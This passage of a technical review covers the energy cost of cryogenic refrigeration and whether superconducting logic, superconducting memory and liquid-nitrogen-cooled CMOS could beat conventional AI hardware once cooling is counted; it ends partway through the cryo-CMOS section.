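Claudet points out that a refrigerator's share of Carnot efficiency depends mostly on its size and hardly at all on its temperature. One reason is the way it expands the gas. A large plant compresses helium at room temperature, removes the heat of compression with cooling water, and then chills the gas in heat exchangers against returning cold helium. Some of the gas drives turbines, giving up energy as work, so it comes out much colder than it would after passing through a valve. *Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* (Rubin, Norman and Radulaski, 2026) explains that above about 40 K, helium warms up when it expands through a valve. A final valve can therefore liquefy the helium only after something else has chilled it.

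Turbines need a large flow of gas, so machines with small flows use pistons or pulse tubes. According to Haberstroh (2024), in *Cryogenic Refrigeration Efficiency Over a Large Range of Temperature*, modern cryogenic turbines are 75% to 86% efficient, up from about 65% in the 1980s, and this improvement increased cooling power by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Haberstroh also reports that a cryocooler in the neck of a storage vessel uses about 14 kilowatt-hours to make a litre of liquid helium, while a turbine plant uses about 2.

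It also makes sense to build large plants with more parts. Heat that flows across a large temperature gap wastes work, and each added turbine or heat exchanger makes the gaps smaller. Haberstroh shows a design for a proposed accelerator in Hamburg with nine turbines, eight main compressors and three cold compressors. That many parts would cost too much for a refrigerator that removes only 5 watts. At CERN, the extra parts were worth buying because a plant's purchase price was similar to the cost of its electricity over ten years, and CERN chose the bids with the lowest total.

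These economies of scale are a problem for superconducting computers, because more efficient circuits need smaller refrigerators. Suppose superconducting logic replaces 1 megawatt of CMOS with a device-level reduction, R, of 10,000. It gives off 100 watts, which is at the bottom of Air Liquide's range. Using the full capacity of one LHC plant would take circuits that replaced 180 megawatts of CMOS. With an S of 230 and no components left at room temperature, the net gain is 10,000/231, or about 43. Cooled by pulse tubes, the same circuits would gain a factor of about 2 at best. A small prototype could therefore come close to breaking even, or use more energy than the CMOS it replaced, even if the same technology worked well in a large data centre.

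### How a dilution refrigerator works

Pulse tubes and helium plants get no colder than a kelvin or two. Superconducting qubits need hundredths of a kelvin, so engineers add a dilution refrigerator, which circulates the rare, light isotope helium-3 through ordinary helium-4.

1. Pulse tubes cool the outer stages to about 50 K and 4 K. Incoming helium-3 gas gives up heat to these stages and condenses.
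2. The liquid passes through a narrow constriction and then through heat exchangers, where colder liquid flowing the other way chills it further.
3. It reaches the mixing chamber, the coldest part. Below about 0.87 K, a mixture of the two isotopes separates into a layer of nearly pure helium-3 and, beneath it, a layer of helium-4 with some helium-3 dissolved in it.
4. Helium-3 atoms absorb heat as they cross from the upper layer into the lower one, much as molecules do when they evaporate. This is the step that cools the qubits.
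5. The lower layer connects to a warmer vessel, the still, at about 1 K. A pump draws vapour from it, and this is almost entirely helium-3 because helium-4 hardly evaporates at that temperature. As helium-3 leaves the still, more crosses the boundary in the mixing chamber.
6. The pump returns the gas to the top of the machine, and the cycle starts again.

Evaporation stops being useful at very low temperatures because almost no vapour forms. Helium-3 still dissolves in helium-4 close to absolute zero, at a concentration of about 6%, so the dilution cycle keeps working. But its cooling power falls with the square of the temperature, so a machine that can remove 100 microwatts at 40 millikelvin can remove only about 25 microwatts at 20 millikelvin.

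### Where a billion to one comes from

According to Croot and colleagues, a typical large dilution refrigerator has two or three pulse tubes and provides 20 to 30 microwatts of cooling at 20 millikelvin. Each pulse tube draws 10 to 15 kilowatts, so together they draw 20 to 45 kilowatts. At 25 microwatts of cooling, that is roughly a billion watts of electricity for each watt of heat removed at 20 millikelvin.

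The division is correct, but it attributes all the electricity to the smallest heat load in the machine. The table below takes the stage capacities of one commercial model, the Bluefors XLD400, from *Engineering cryogenic setups for 100-qubit scale superconducting circuit systems* (Krinner, Storz and colleagues, 2018). The last column gives the electricity a perfect refrigerator would need to remove each load.

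| Stage | Heat it can absorb | Ideal electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 K stage | 30 W at 45 K | 170 W |
| 4 K stage | 1.5 W at 4.2 K | 106 W |
| Still | 40 mW at 1.2 K | 10 W |
| Cold plate | 200 µW at 0.14 K | 0.4 W |
| Mixing chamber | 19 µW at 0.02 K | 0.3 W |

The mixing chamber accounts for 0.3 watts of the ideal total of 286 watts, or about a thousandth. Almost all the rest goes to the two stages that the pulse tubes cool.

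Designers also try to put heat on those stages. Qubits respond to very weak microwave pulses, but a cable from room temperature also carries thermal noise, which must be made about a million times weaker before it reaches them. Engineers therefore send a strong signal and weaken it, along with the noise, on the way down. In an example from Krinner and colleagues, attenuators at the 4 K stage, the cold plate and the mixing chamber each let through 1% of the power that reaches them. The 4 K stage then absorbs 99% of the signal's power, the cold plate 0.99% and the mixing chamber 0.0099%. Applying the mixing chamber's billion-to-one ratio to the whole signal would overstate the load there about 10,000 times.

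A continuous 1-milliwatt signal on this machine would use less than 0.1% of the cooling capacity at 4 K, 0.5% at the mixing chamber and 5% at the cold plate. The cold plate would therefore reach its limit first, even though the mixing chamber has the worst S. For a quantum computer, the refrigerator's total electricity draw per qubit it can support is a better measure than S at the coldest stage.

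Stages between 4 K and 50 K can absorb even more of the heat. Bluefors (2023) found that its PT450 could absorb 3.78 watts at 10 K, partway along the regenerator, without losing any capacity at 4.2 K. With the same model of compressor, the PT425 removes 2.7 watts at 4.2 K, while a cold head designed for 20 K removes 28 watts at that temperature. Electronics that can work at 10 or 20 K instead of 4 K therefore need much less refrigeration.

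### Platforms for a thousand qubits

The largest platforms combine several of these machines. The Bluefors KIDE, which cools IBM's Quantum System Two in Japan, has three dilution units and nine pulse tubes. It can support more than 1,000 qubits and over 4,000 radio-frequency lines, according to Quartz. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (Kawabata, 2026) lists its cooling power as 90 microwatts at the coldest stage, three times that of a conventional Bluefors machine. If each pulse tube draws 10 to 15 kilowatts, the KIDE still uses 1.0 to 1.5 billion watts of electricity per watt of cooling at that stage, so it has room for more qubits but is no more efficient.

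Two other designs in Kawabata's comparison provide much more cooling at 4 K, where large plants have an advantage. IBM's Goldeneye, a concept cryostat, can absorb 24 watts at that temperature. Fermilab's Colossus can absorb 200 watts there and 300 microwatts at its coldest stage. Removing 200 watts with PT450s would take 40 of them and at least a megawatt. A helium plant with an S of 440 would use 88 kilowatts, and a plant half as efficient would use 176 kilowatts.

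### Losses outside the rating

A rated S usually describes a machine at full load, with the heat arriving right at the refrigerator. Working systems are rarely like that.

Haberstroh warns that all cryogenic plants lose efficiency at part load. If a plant with an S of 230 still drew 70% of its full power at half load, its S would rise to 322. Designers make this worse when each adds a safety margin, because three successive margins of 50% produce a plant more than three times the size needed. CERN gave power consumption at low load a one-third weight when choosing its refrigerators. Its operators later found that one plant could serve two sections of the ring while the accelerator ran below its design intensity. They switched off two plants, which saved 8 megawatts, and ran the whole system on about 25 of its 40 installed megawatts.

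Some cooling is also lost in distribution. Claudet expresses the cooling supplied to one 3.3-kilometre section of the LHC as the minimum work needed to produce it. Of 1,137 kilowatts, 773 (68%) reach the magnets and other equipment. The rest is lost to pressure drops, valves, heat exchangers and mixing between warm and cold gas. Dividing 230 by 68% gives an effective S of about 340. Pipes in a computer hall would be much shorter and should lose less, though Croot and colleagues list distribution losses among the obstacles to cooling quantum computers with helium plants.

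The heat leaking in along cables is hard to reduce because materials that conduct heat badly also tend to conduct electricity badly. Thin steel cables carry little heat in from the room but warm up more when they carry signals. Superconducting cables avoid this trade-off, but only where the refrigerator is cold enough for them to superconduct. The XLD400 refrigerator reaches 6 millikelvin when empty and 14 millikelvin with wiring that Krinner and colleagues designed for 50 qubits. They calculated that its cooling could support at least 150 qubits, or up to about 1,000 with further improvements, if there were space for the cables.

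Some plants also use liquid nitrogen to chill the helium before it reaches the turbines. According to Radebaugh, this roughly doubles the output of one common type of helium liquefier. The plant's own meter doesn't record the electricity used to make the nitrogen, so an S that leaves it out is too low.

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat in cooling water. Each LHC refrigerator passes up to 3.5 megawatts to its water supply, and even a PT450 needs 17 litres of water a minute. Pumps and cooling towers use electricity that compressor ratings don't include. CERN specified cooling water at 23°C and considered going as low as 15°C in winter, which would lower the Carnot minimum for the energy needed by about 3%.

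Large refrigeration plants take days or weeks to cool down or warm up, so they normally run around the clock and stop about once a year. An AI operator who turned off a cold computer's logic overnight would still pay for much of its refrigeration. CERN's system was available about 95% of the time while the accelerator was running, which is good for a machine of its complexity. But a data centre that relied on one plant with the same availability would be out of service for about 18 days a year.

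### Helium-3

Superconducting logic at 4 K can use ordinary helium, and the Large Hadron Collider holds 130 tonnes of it. Dilution refrigerators also need helium-3, which comes mainly from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the United States and Russia maintain for nuclear weapons. Croot and colleagues put world production of helium-3 over many years at around 10,000 litres a year, most of it for uses other than quantum computing. Some suppliers now also collect helium-3 from heavy-water reactors, including in Canada.

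A dilution unit needs about 20 litres of helium-3, and the paper's figure for a recent IBM system is about 25 qubits per litre. At that rate, a computer with 100,000 physical qubits would need 4,000 litres, or 40% of a year's world production, and one with a million would need four years' worth. The gas circulates in a closed loop, so each machine needs to be filled only once, but several companies building at once would compete for a small supply. McCollum, Bhanja and colleagues similarly estimate in *Energy and physical resource impacts of quantum computing merit greater attention* that a year's American production might fill only a small number of large machines.

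There are several ways to use less helium-3. Running the mixing chamber slightly warmer gives more cooling from the same amount of gas, but the extra thermal noise causes more errors. Magnetic refrigerators can reach these temperatures by repeatedly magnetising and demagnetising a salt, and Croot and colleagues suggest them as a supplement. McCollum and colleagues point to qubits that work above 1 or 2 K, whose refrigerators would need little or no helium-3 and much less electricity for each watt of heat removed.

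## Laboratory measurements of superconducting logic and memory

A superconducting switch at 4 K must use far less energy than a transistor to offset the energy its refrigerator uses. Blackburn puts the switching energy of a modern CMOS transistor at about 100 attojoules (10⁻¹⁶ joules). To break even, a superconducting switch must use less than 0.4 attojoules if a plant like CERN's cools it (S = 230), and less than 0.01 attojoules in the smallest pulse tubes (S = 10,000). Some laboratory circuits meet these targets, but others miss them by a wide margin.

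### How a Josephson junction switches

The electrons in a superconductor move together as a single quantum wave. Pairs of electrons can tunnel through the thin barrier in a Josephson junction, and the resulting current depends on φ, the difference in phase between the waves on the two sides:

I = I<sub>c</sub> sin φ

Since sin φ can't exceed 1, the junction carries at most I<sub>c</sub>, its critical current, without resistance. Whenever the phase changes, a voltage appears:

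V = (Φ₀/2π) × dφ/dt

Here Φ₀ is the magnetic flux quantum, 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers, which is Planck's constant divided by twice the electron's charge.

In a logic circuit, each junction carries a steady bias current a little below I<sub>c</sub>. An incoming pulse pushes the total current above I<sub>c</sub>, so φ advances by one full turn and then settles. This produces a voltage pulse whose integral over time is exactly Φ₀, whatever its shape. The pulse is typically less than a millivolt high and lasts a few picoseconds.

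A superconducting loop can store a bit that arrives as a pulse. The magnetic flux through the loop comes only in whole multiples of the same quantity, Φ₀, so the pulse leaves one flux quantum there, held by a current that circulates without loss.

The junction gives off heat only while the voltage lasts. The current stays close to I<sub>c</sub> during the pulse, so the energy is roughly

E ≈ I<sub>c</sub> × ∫V dt = I<sub>c</sub>Φ₀

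Switching a junction with a critical current of 0.1 milliamps takes 0.21 attojoules, about 500 times less than the transistor uses and 5,000 times the Landauer limit at 4.2 K. A smaller critical current would save energy, but thermal noise would then trigger the junction by accident. *Energy-Efficient Single Flux Quantum Technology* (Mukhanov, 2011) puts the practical minimum at about 0.1 milliamps for a circuit at 4 K.

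Cooling would cancel most or all of a 500-fold energy saving. With cooling included, a circuit that used I<sub>c</sub>Φ₀ per switch would need half as much energy as the transistor if S were 230, but twice as much if S were 1,000, the usual assumption in this field. However, comparing single switches leaves out the energy used in wiring, where superconductors have an advantage. A pulse can travel along a superconducting wire almost without loss, whereas charging the wires takes much of the energy in a CMOS chip.

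### RSFQ and its bias resistors

Rapid single flux quantum (RSFQ) logic represents a 1 as a pulse within a clock period and a 0 as the absence of one. By 2011, engineers had run an RSFQ frequency divider at 770 gigahertz and a small RSFQ microprocessor at 20 gigahertz (Herr, Herr and colleagues, 2011, *Ultra-Low-Power Superconductor Logic*).

The trouble is the power supply. Each gate draws its bias current I<sub>b</sub> through a resistor from a common supply at voltage V<sub>b</sub>, and this uses a power of I<sub>b</sub>V<sub>b</sub> whether or not the gate does anything. A junction that switches f times a second uses only I<sub>b</sub>Φ₀f. The ratio of wasted to useful power is therefore

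V<sub>b</sub>/(Φ₀f)

With the usual supply of 2.6 millivolts and a 20-gigahertz clock, the ratio is about 60. Mukhanov's figures for a typical gate are 13 nanowatts for switching and 800 nanowatts for the resistors. These total 41 attojoules per clock cycle, or more than 9 femtojoules after cooling with an S of 230. A CMOS gate contains several transistors and some wiring, but it would use much less. Herr and colleagues give a ratio of ten to one, which matches the formula for a 1-millivolt supply and a clock near 50 gigahertz.

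Engineers first tried lowering the supply voltage, adding inductors to keep neighbouring gates from disturbing each other. At 0.6 millivolts and 30 gigahertz, the power used by the resistors falls to about 10 times that used by the junctions, but the circuit tolerates less variation in its components. In one signal-processing circuit with this supply, total power fell fourfold, but the resistors still used about 40 times as much power as the junctions because the circuit ran at only 7 gigahertz.

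Two later designs, ERSFQ and eSFQ, replace each bias resistor with an inductor and another Josephson junction. The extra junction limits the current without resistance, so the circuit uses no power when its clock is off. Mukhanov, who worked at HYPRES, the company behind the designs, stresses that they keep most of the existing RSFQ gates. The supply voltage only needs to be Φ₀ times the clock frequency, or 41 microvolts at 20 gigahertz. When a gate is idle, its limiting junction switches in its place, so a running circuit uses much the same power whatever data it handles. These designs remove the sixtyfold waste, but each switching event still uses about I<sub>c</sub>Φ₀ of energy.

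### Reciprocal quantum logic

Reciprocal quantum logic (RQL) removes the resistors by using alternating current. A microwave signal runs along a superconducting line past all the gates, powering and clocking them. A 1 consists of two pulses of opposite polarity, half a cycle apart. The first performs the logic operation and the second resets the gate.

Herr and colleagues, then at the defence company Northrop Grumman, measured how much power the junctions absorb when they switch. Their test circuit was a 200-bit shift register, a chain that passes each bit along by one place per clock cycle. It had 1,600 niobium junctions with an average critical current of 0.17 milliamps and ran in liquid helium at 2 to 12 gigahertz. The clock signal returned to room temperature after crossing the chip, so they could compare its strength when the register was full of 1s and when it was full of 0s. The difference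 was the power the switching junctions had absorbed.

With random data at 6 gigahertz, the 800 junctions on each clock line together used 0.6 microwatts. A junction switches twice for each 1, and half the bits were 1s, so each switch used about 0.12 attojoules, roughly a third of I<sub>c</sub>Φ₀. The energy is lower because pulses reach each junction early in the clock cycle, while the bias current is still low.

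Herr and colleagues measured energy in a working RQL circuit, but their paper's best-known number is a projection that RQL could cut wall-plug power 300-fold compared with CMOS, assuming 1,000 watts of refrigeration per watt dissipated at 4.2 K. They also say that their circuits do nearly a thousand times as many operations per joule as high-performance CMOS. If that comparison excludes cooling, the assumed refrigeration power would cancel the whole advantage. A 300-fold net gain would need a device-level reduction of about 300,000-fold.

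The paper does not state the CMOS energy behind its projection. At 0.12 attojoules, a 300-fold gain implies that CMOS uses about 38 femtojoules for each switch of a single junction. NVIDIA's Rubin uses about 40 femtojoules for a complete 4-bit operation. The projection is therefore far too generous for current AI hardware, whether or not it was accurate for the chips of 2011.

Mukhanov objects that the part of RQL's clock power that returns from the chip still turns into heat at room temperature. That matters little in this experiment, because the clock line carried about 12.5 microwatts, while removing 0.6 microwatts at 4.2 K takes about 600 microwatts with an S of 1,000. He also doubts that designers could keep several clock phases aligned across a large chip. Herr and colleagues calculate that timing in a million-junction circuit would vary by only 1% of the clock period, but they had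 built nothing near that size.

### The adiabatic quantum flux parametron

The adiabatic quantum flux parametron (AQFP) gets much further below I<sub>c</sub>Φ₀ by changing state gradually. Its core is a small loop with two Josephson junctions, whose state behaves like a ball in a valley. A clock current slowly splits the valley in two. As it splits, a weak input current tilts the ground so that the ball settles on the left or the right, and its side determines whether the output current represents a 0 or a 1. The ball never drops far, so little energy is lost. As in adiabatic CMOS, a slower clock reduces the loss further.

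In RSFQ, a larger critical current makes errors rarer but increases the energy used each time a junction switches. An ideal parametron would avoid this trade-off. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025) explains that its error rate would depend on the height of an energy barrier, while its energy use would depend on the temperature. Designers could then raise the barrier to reduce errors without increasing energy use. The paper also quotes an early warning that the required shapes of the energy landscape might not be physically possible.

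Takeuchi (2023) reports an AQFP circuit that used 1.4 zeptojoules per junction at 4.2 K, which is 24 times the thermal energy kT and 35 times the Landauer limit. The largest AQFP demonstration is MANA, a 4-bit microprocessor with 21,460 junctions. A team at Yokohama National University built it and ran its data-processing part at up to 2.5 gigahertz. The designers estimated that it would be 80 times as energy-efficient as modern CMOS with cooling included.

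That estimate is based on the energy of individual junctions. According to Takeuchi, the 1.4 zeptojoules comes from an AQFP circuit other than MANA. Multiplying it by 1,001 to include cooling at an S of 1,000 gives 1.4 attojoules per switch, about 70 times less than Blackburn's figure for a transistor. The 80-fold advantage is therefore roughly the result of comparing one junction with one transistor. Blackburn makes the same kind of comparison, using about 1 zeptojoule per operation and the same cooling factor, and gets an advantage of about 100-fold.

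The result depends heavily on the refrigerator. The table compares the circuit families with a transistor that uses 100 attojoules, assuming everything is cold. An entry below 1 means that the circuit uses more energy than the transistor once cooling is counted.

| Circuit | Energy per switch at about 4 K | Gain at S = 230 | Gain at S = 1,000 | Gain at S = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSFQ with bias resistors | 9.5 aJ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
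| Circuit using I<sub>c</sub>Φ₀ per switch | 0.21 aJ | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| RQL shift register, measured | 0.12 aJ | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| AQFP, at 1.4 zJ | 0.0014 aJ | 310 | 71 | 14 |

The gains in the table also depend on the energy assumed for a transistor. In 2011 Mukhanov assumed that the practical energy of CMOS, including wiring, was a million times the room-temperature Landauer limit, or about 3 femtojoules. That figure would make every gain about 30 times larger, but RQL's gain would still be only a factor of 23 at an S of 1,000.

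AQFP is the only family in the table with a large margin, but its energy is also the hardest to measure. Blackburn's measured upper limit is ten million times her simulated energy per switch. If the true value were near that limit, AQFP would be far worse than CMOS. Nothing suggests that it is so high, but the experiment could not have distinguished a 1-zeptojoule switch from one that used a thousand times as much energy.

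In one experiment with reversible superconducting shift registers, moving a bit one place dissipated less than the Landauer limit at speeds up to about 1.4 gigahertz. This is possible because the limit applies to erasing information, and moving a bit erases nothing. A less uniform version of the circuit used about 16 times the limit.

Other families include clockless ones and pulse-conserving logic, a later design that also takes its timing from an AC supply. *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing* notes that the families differ even in how they represent a bit, so gates and memory cells from one are not directly compatible with those from another.

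### Links between chips

*Lecture 5*, from a course on superconducting electronics, cites a demonstration of superconducting chips exchanging data at 117 gigabits per second with fewer than one error in 10¹⁵ bits. Herr and colleagues cited 60 gigabits per second in 2011. The notes recommend single-flux-quantum circuits for these links because they can drive long lines, and adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) circuits for the computing itself because they use less power.

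Sending results out of the refrigerator is harder. The signals are about a millivolt, but a CMOS chip needs hundreds of millivolts. The amplifiers on the RQL test chip raised its output to only 2 millivolts. Amplifying the signals further adds heat in the cold part or requires more equipment outside it. The speed of a link between two cold chips does not show how much energy it takes to connect a cold processor to warm memory.

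### Why the circuits are so large

MANA has 21,460 junctions, while an H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors, nearly four million times as many. Better manufacturing could narrow the gap, since the RQL chip had features 1.5 micrometres wide and only four metal layers, but part of the gap comes from physical limits.

A loop stores one flux quantum, Φ₀, when its inductance L and circulating current I satisfy LI ≈ Φ₀. At 0.1 milliamps, L has to be about 21 picohenries. The clock line on the RQL chip had an inductance of 0.3 picohenries per micrometre, so a loop made from similar wire would need about 70 micrometres of it. Narrower wire has more inductance per micrometre, so less of it is needed. But reducing the current to save energy increases the inductance required, so more efficient circuits tend to need larger coils.

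Shrinking a superconducting loop without changing the wire lowers its inductance, so the loop needs more current to hold the same flux quantum. Stockholm University's *Word and bit line operation of a 1x1 μm2 superconducting vortex-based memory* gives this as the reason RSFQ circuits cannot shrink as transistors did, and calls the lack of dense memory the main bottleneck for superconducting electronics. The best RSFQ random-access memory takes up about 100 square micrometres per bit.

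An AI model with 100 billion 4-bit weights contains 4 × 10¹¹ bits. At 100 square micrometres per bit, they would take up 40 square metres of chip, or more than 500 standard wafers. Superconducting nanowire loops have reached 2.6 megabits per square centimetre, which would reduce the area to about 15 square metres. But the array that reached this density held only 16 bits and worked at 1.3 K, where cooling takes more electricity than at 4 K.

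Blackburn improved the small, fast memory next to AQFP logic. Her design passes bits around a loop in sequence instead of giving each one its own address, which requires fewer junctions. It stores 760 bits per square millimetre, compared with 1.66 in earlier AQFP work. This suits AI programs, which read their weights in a predictable order. But at that density the same model would still cover more than 500 square metres, so this kind of memory can hold only the data in immediate use.

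### Smaller memory cells

The Stockholm device stores a bit in a one-micrometre square, a hundred times smaller than an RSFQ cell. It uses a vortex, a whirlpool of current that carries one flux quantum through a superconducting film. The film needs no large loop because the vortex holds the flux. At that size, 100 billion weights would fit on about six wafers, not counting the circuits that select and read each cell.

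A vortex memory bit drew press coverage in October 2026 for its energy use. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied single vortices in a 55-nanometre-thick niobium film at 4.2 K. Defects in the film create sites where a vortex tends to settle. When two of these sites are a few nanometres to tens of nanometres apart, the vortex can represent 0 at one and 1 at the other.

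Researchers used an alternating current to push a vortex back and forth at up to 150 kilohertz, and tracked it with a magnetic sensor on the tip of a microscope probe. The heat was far too small to measure with a thermometer, so they calculated the work from the force on the vortex and how far its motion lagged behind that force. The lag occurs because a vortex that has to jump over a barrier returns late. At the pair of sites that needed the least energy, a full cycle took about four times the Landauer limit.

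A cycle differs from an erasure because it contains two jumps, there and back, and the vortex always starts from a known position. An erasure needs one jump at most, and none if the bit already has the right value, which is true half the time. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated an erasure, using a model fitted to the measurements, and got about five times the limit at 150 kilohertz, which is the figure in the headlines. They expect about ten times the limit at speeds of up to 250 megahertz, more than a thousand times faster than they could test.

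The bit also held data poorly. With no current applied, heat made the vortex hop between the two sites about 7,000 times a second, so the bit would lose its data in a fraction of a millisecond. The most stable pair of sites would keep a bit practically forever, but each cycle there used 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 750 times the limit. A compromise looks possible because stability rises exponentially with barrier height. Another pair had a barrier only about twice as high as the first pair's, and the simulation predicted that it would flip by accident about once in twelve days.

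Fridman and colleagues include no cooling factor. With an S of 1,000, five times the Landauer limit at 4.2 K becomes about 0.2 attojoules at the wall, or 70 times the limit at room temperature. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, mentions a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips and warns that refrigeration shrinks it considerably. The same S would reduce it to about a thousand-fold, and only for changing the bit. Moving a bit out of the memory beside a GPU takes about 4 picojoules, nearly all of it outside the storage cell, and the vortex experiment had no wiring to select a bit and only a microscope to read it.

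A month later, researchers at MIT described a different cell, in which a thin superconducting film lies between two magnetic layers (Mullen, 2026, *A tiny superconducting sandwich could help computers use less energy*). The film carries current without resistance when the layers' magnetisations point in opposite directions, representing a 1, and has resistance when they point the same way, representing a 0. According to Yam News, a short electrical pulse heats the chosen cell while a weak magnetic field sets its state, leaving the data in neighbouring cells unchanged. The cell then needs no power to retain its bit. But each write releases heat at the cold stage, so the cell's usefulness for data that change often will depend on the energy of that pulse.

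### Chips modelled on neurons

Some groups want to use superconductors to build hardware that works more like a brain than a GPU. Primavera and Shainline analyse a design in which artificial neurons signal with light, and a superconducting nanowire at each connection detects it. A circuit of Josephson junctions adds up the signals, and a current circulating in a loop stores the strength of the connection, called its weight. Storing each weight where the circuit uses it would save most of the energy needed to fetch weights from memory.

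Their energy figures are calculated. The nanowire has an inductance of about 100 nanohenries and carries 10 microamps, so each detection releases ½LI², or 5 attojoules. The light that reaches the detector adds 0.9 attojoules, but producing it takes much more energy because light sources are inefficient and some light is lost on the way. If 1% of the source's energy reached the detector, each signal would use 95 attojoules at low temperature and, with their assumed S of 1,000, about 95 femtojoules of electricity from the wall. A Rubin GPU uses about 80 femtojoules for the multiplication and addition that correspond to one connection, so any energy advantage for the neural chip would have to come from avoiding memory traffic.

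Manufacturing is another difficulty. The best yield that Primavera and Shainline cite for these detectors is 99.7%, so about 3,000 detectors on a chip with a million would not work, though a neural network can tolerate some faults. Superconducting circuits also run at low voltages, which makes it hard for them to switch on the semiconductor light source that every neuron in this design needs.

Great Sky, a start-up that develops superconducting neural hardware, ran a test on data from a fusion reactor in 2026. Fusion data is suitable for testing very fast hardware because a plasma can become unstable in milliseconds. However, a chip can be fast and accurate on such data and still use more electricity than a GPU, so a claim about energy would need measurements of the heat released at cryogenic temperatures and the power drawn by the refrigerator and room-temperature electronics.

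### Clock power and errors

An RSFQ chip with 10,000 junctions needs about 1 amp of bias current, and one with a million junctions would need about 100 amps if designers fed every gate separately. Cables thick enough for such currents carry a lot of heat into the refrigerator. An alternating supply needs much less current because the same current passes through a line of gates. Herr and colleagues calculate that a million RQL junctions would need only 15 milliamps.

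The clock line also loses some power. Herr and colleagues cite losses of about 1% per wavelength in superconducting lines. At that rate, the line in their experiment would lose 2.3% of the clock power, or 0.29 microwatts, about half as much as the junctions used. Spread over 800 junctions at 6 gigahertz, the loss would be 60 zeptojoules per junction in each cycle.

AQFP also runs on an alternating clock. If its clock lines lost as much per junction, they would release 43 times as much heat as the 1.4-zeptojoule switches, and the gain over a transistor at an S of 1,000 would fall from 71-fold to 1.6-fold. A well-designed AQFP chip might lose much less, but at these energies the clock network can easily release more heat than the logic.

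AQFP circuits also need extra junctions for timing. According to Blackburn, the clock needs at least three phases to move data in the right direction, and each input must arrive in step with its phase. Extra buffers hold signals that arrive early. Copying a signal also takes extra gates, because each gate has a weak output and can drive few others. Blackburn built a circuit that accepts data on an unknown phase and outputs it on a known one, which should make it easier to connect separate chips.

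Errors have been rare in the best tests. Herr and colleagues ran an RQL logic circuit at 6 gigahertz for 30 hours without detecting one, which puts the error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. A processor with a million such gates would perform 6 × 10¹⁵ gate operations a second, so it could still make up to six errors a second within that bound. They extrapolate from how errors increased near the limits of the gate's bias current, and argue that the true rate is too small to measure and would stay below 10⁻⁴⁰ even with junctions a tenth the size. The extrapolation assumes that noise is the only cause of errors. On a large chip, stray magnetic flux can also become trapped in the film as it cools and disturb nearby gates. Blackburn lists this as a problem for RSFQ and says that AQFP tolerates it better.

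### From a switch to a system

Even a simple superconducting circuit can use a thousand times as much energy as a single switch. *Attojoule superconducting thermal logic and memories* (Wang, 2025) describes a superconducting channel that a tiny heater turns on and off with attojoules of energy. Logic gates built from these switches use a few femtojoules. With an S of 1,000, that becomes a few picojoules per gate, far more than a GPU uses for a whole 4-bit operation.

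The efficiency of AQFP depends heavily on how many junctions an operation takes. If all of MANA's 21,460 junctions used 1.4 zeptojoules per clock cycle, the processor would use 30 femtojoules per cycle after cooling with an S of 1,000. If it completed one 4-bit operation per cycle, it would be only about a third more efficient than Rubin, despite the 80-fold advantage of its switches. MANA is a general-purpose processor, and a circuit designed only for multiplication should need far fewer junctions per operation. But measuring the energy of one junction doesn't show how many fewer, or how often the junctions would switch with the clock when they had no data to process.

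Metering the refrigerator's electricity in an experiment like this wouldn't help either. At 2.5 gigahertz, MANA's switches would give off about 75 nanowatts by the same calculation. Even the smallest pulse tube in the Bluefors range draws several kilowatts, and it would draw about the same with MANA switched off. Using all of its half-watt cooling capacity would take nearly seven million MANA processors if their clock lines and cables added no heat. An S of 1,000 would also require a much more efficient refrigerator than this one. To measure the net gain directly, someone would have to build a machine large enough to use a helium plant's cooling capacity, give it enough memory for a real model, and meter the whole system while it did the same work as a GPU.

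## Conventional chips cooled with liquid nitrogen

A chip at 77 K needs far less refrigeration than one at 4 K, and it can use transistors much like those that factories already make. With real refrigerators, it has to use 11 to 21 times less energy to break even, compared with 231 times less for a superconducting circuit cooled by one of CERN's plants. Cooling has cut the energy use of most measured and simulated logic circuits by a factor of 1.6 to 8. The reduction is larger for memory that is idle much of the time, because cooling stops the leakage that accounts for most of its energy use.

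### What cooling does to a transistor

A transistor switches more sharply in the cold. In *The future is frozen*, Saligram, Raychowdhury and Datta (2023) measured transistors from a 14-nanometre process and found that changing the current tenfold took about 65 millivolts of gate voltage at 300 K but only 22 at 77 K. Reducing the current by a factor of ten million, a reasonable standard for "off", therefore takes 455 millivolts at room temperature and 154 in liquid nitrogen. At a fixed voltage, leakage falls exponentially as the chip cools.

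Cooling also lowers the resistance of a chip's wires. The resistivity of copper at 77 K is about 15% of its room-temperature value, according to Min (2024), in *Fast and Power-Efficient Cryogenic CMOS Computer Architecture*. The thinnest wires gain less, because much of their resistance comes from electrons scattering off surfaces and crystal boundaries, which cooling does not reduce. Lower resistance makes signals faster but does not change the energy needed to charge the wire.

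A chip built for room temperature has less room to reduce its supply voltage when cold, because cooling raises its transistors' threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which they start to conduct. In the 14-nanometre devices, the threshold rose by about 0.1 volts as they cooled from 300 K to 4 K. He, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Cryo-CMOS Technology with V<sub>TH</sub> <0.2V and I<sub>on</sub> >1.2mA/um for High-Peformance Computing*, simulated a simple oscillator made from standard 28-nanometre transistors and found that, with a 0.6-volt supply, it stopped working at 77 K.

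Implanting a smaller dose of the dopant beside the channel solved this. The fabricated transistors had thresholds of 0.11 and 0.17 volts at 77 K and carried enough current on a 0.6-volt supply. They would leak heavily at room temperature, so a chip made from them would be useful only when cold. In a simulated encryption circuit at the same clock speed, they cut power by 37%, from 2.03 to 1.28 milliwatts. Including a refrigerator with a specific power (S) of 10 would raise the total to 14 milliwatts, about seven times what the original circuit used.

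StatNano (2023) reports that IBM has also demonstrated an advanced transistor optimised for liquid-nitrogen cooling. But designers still lack tools. Saligram and colleagues found no commercial-grade transistor models for temperatures below −55°C. *Cryogenic Recharacterization of a Commercial 22 nm FD-SOI Foundry Standard-Cell Library* (2026) is part of the effort to fill that gap.

### How far the voltage has to fall

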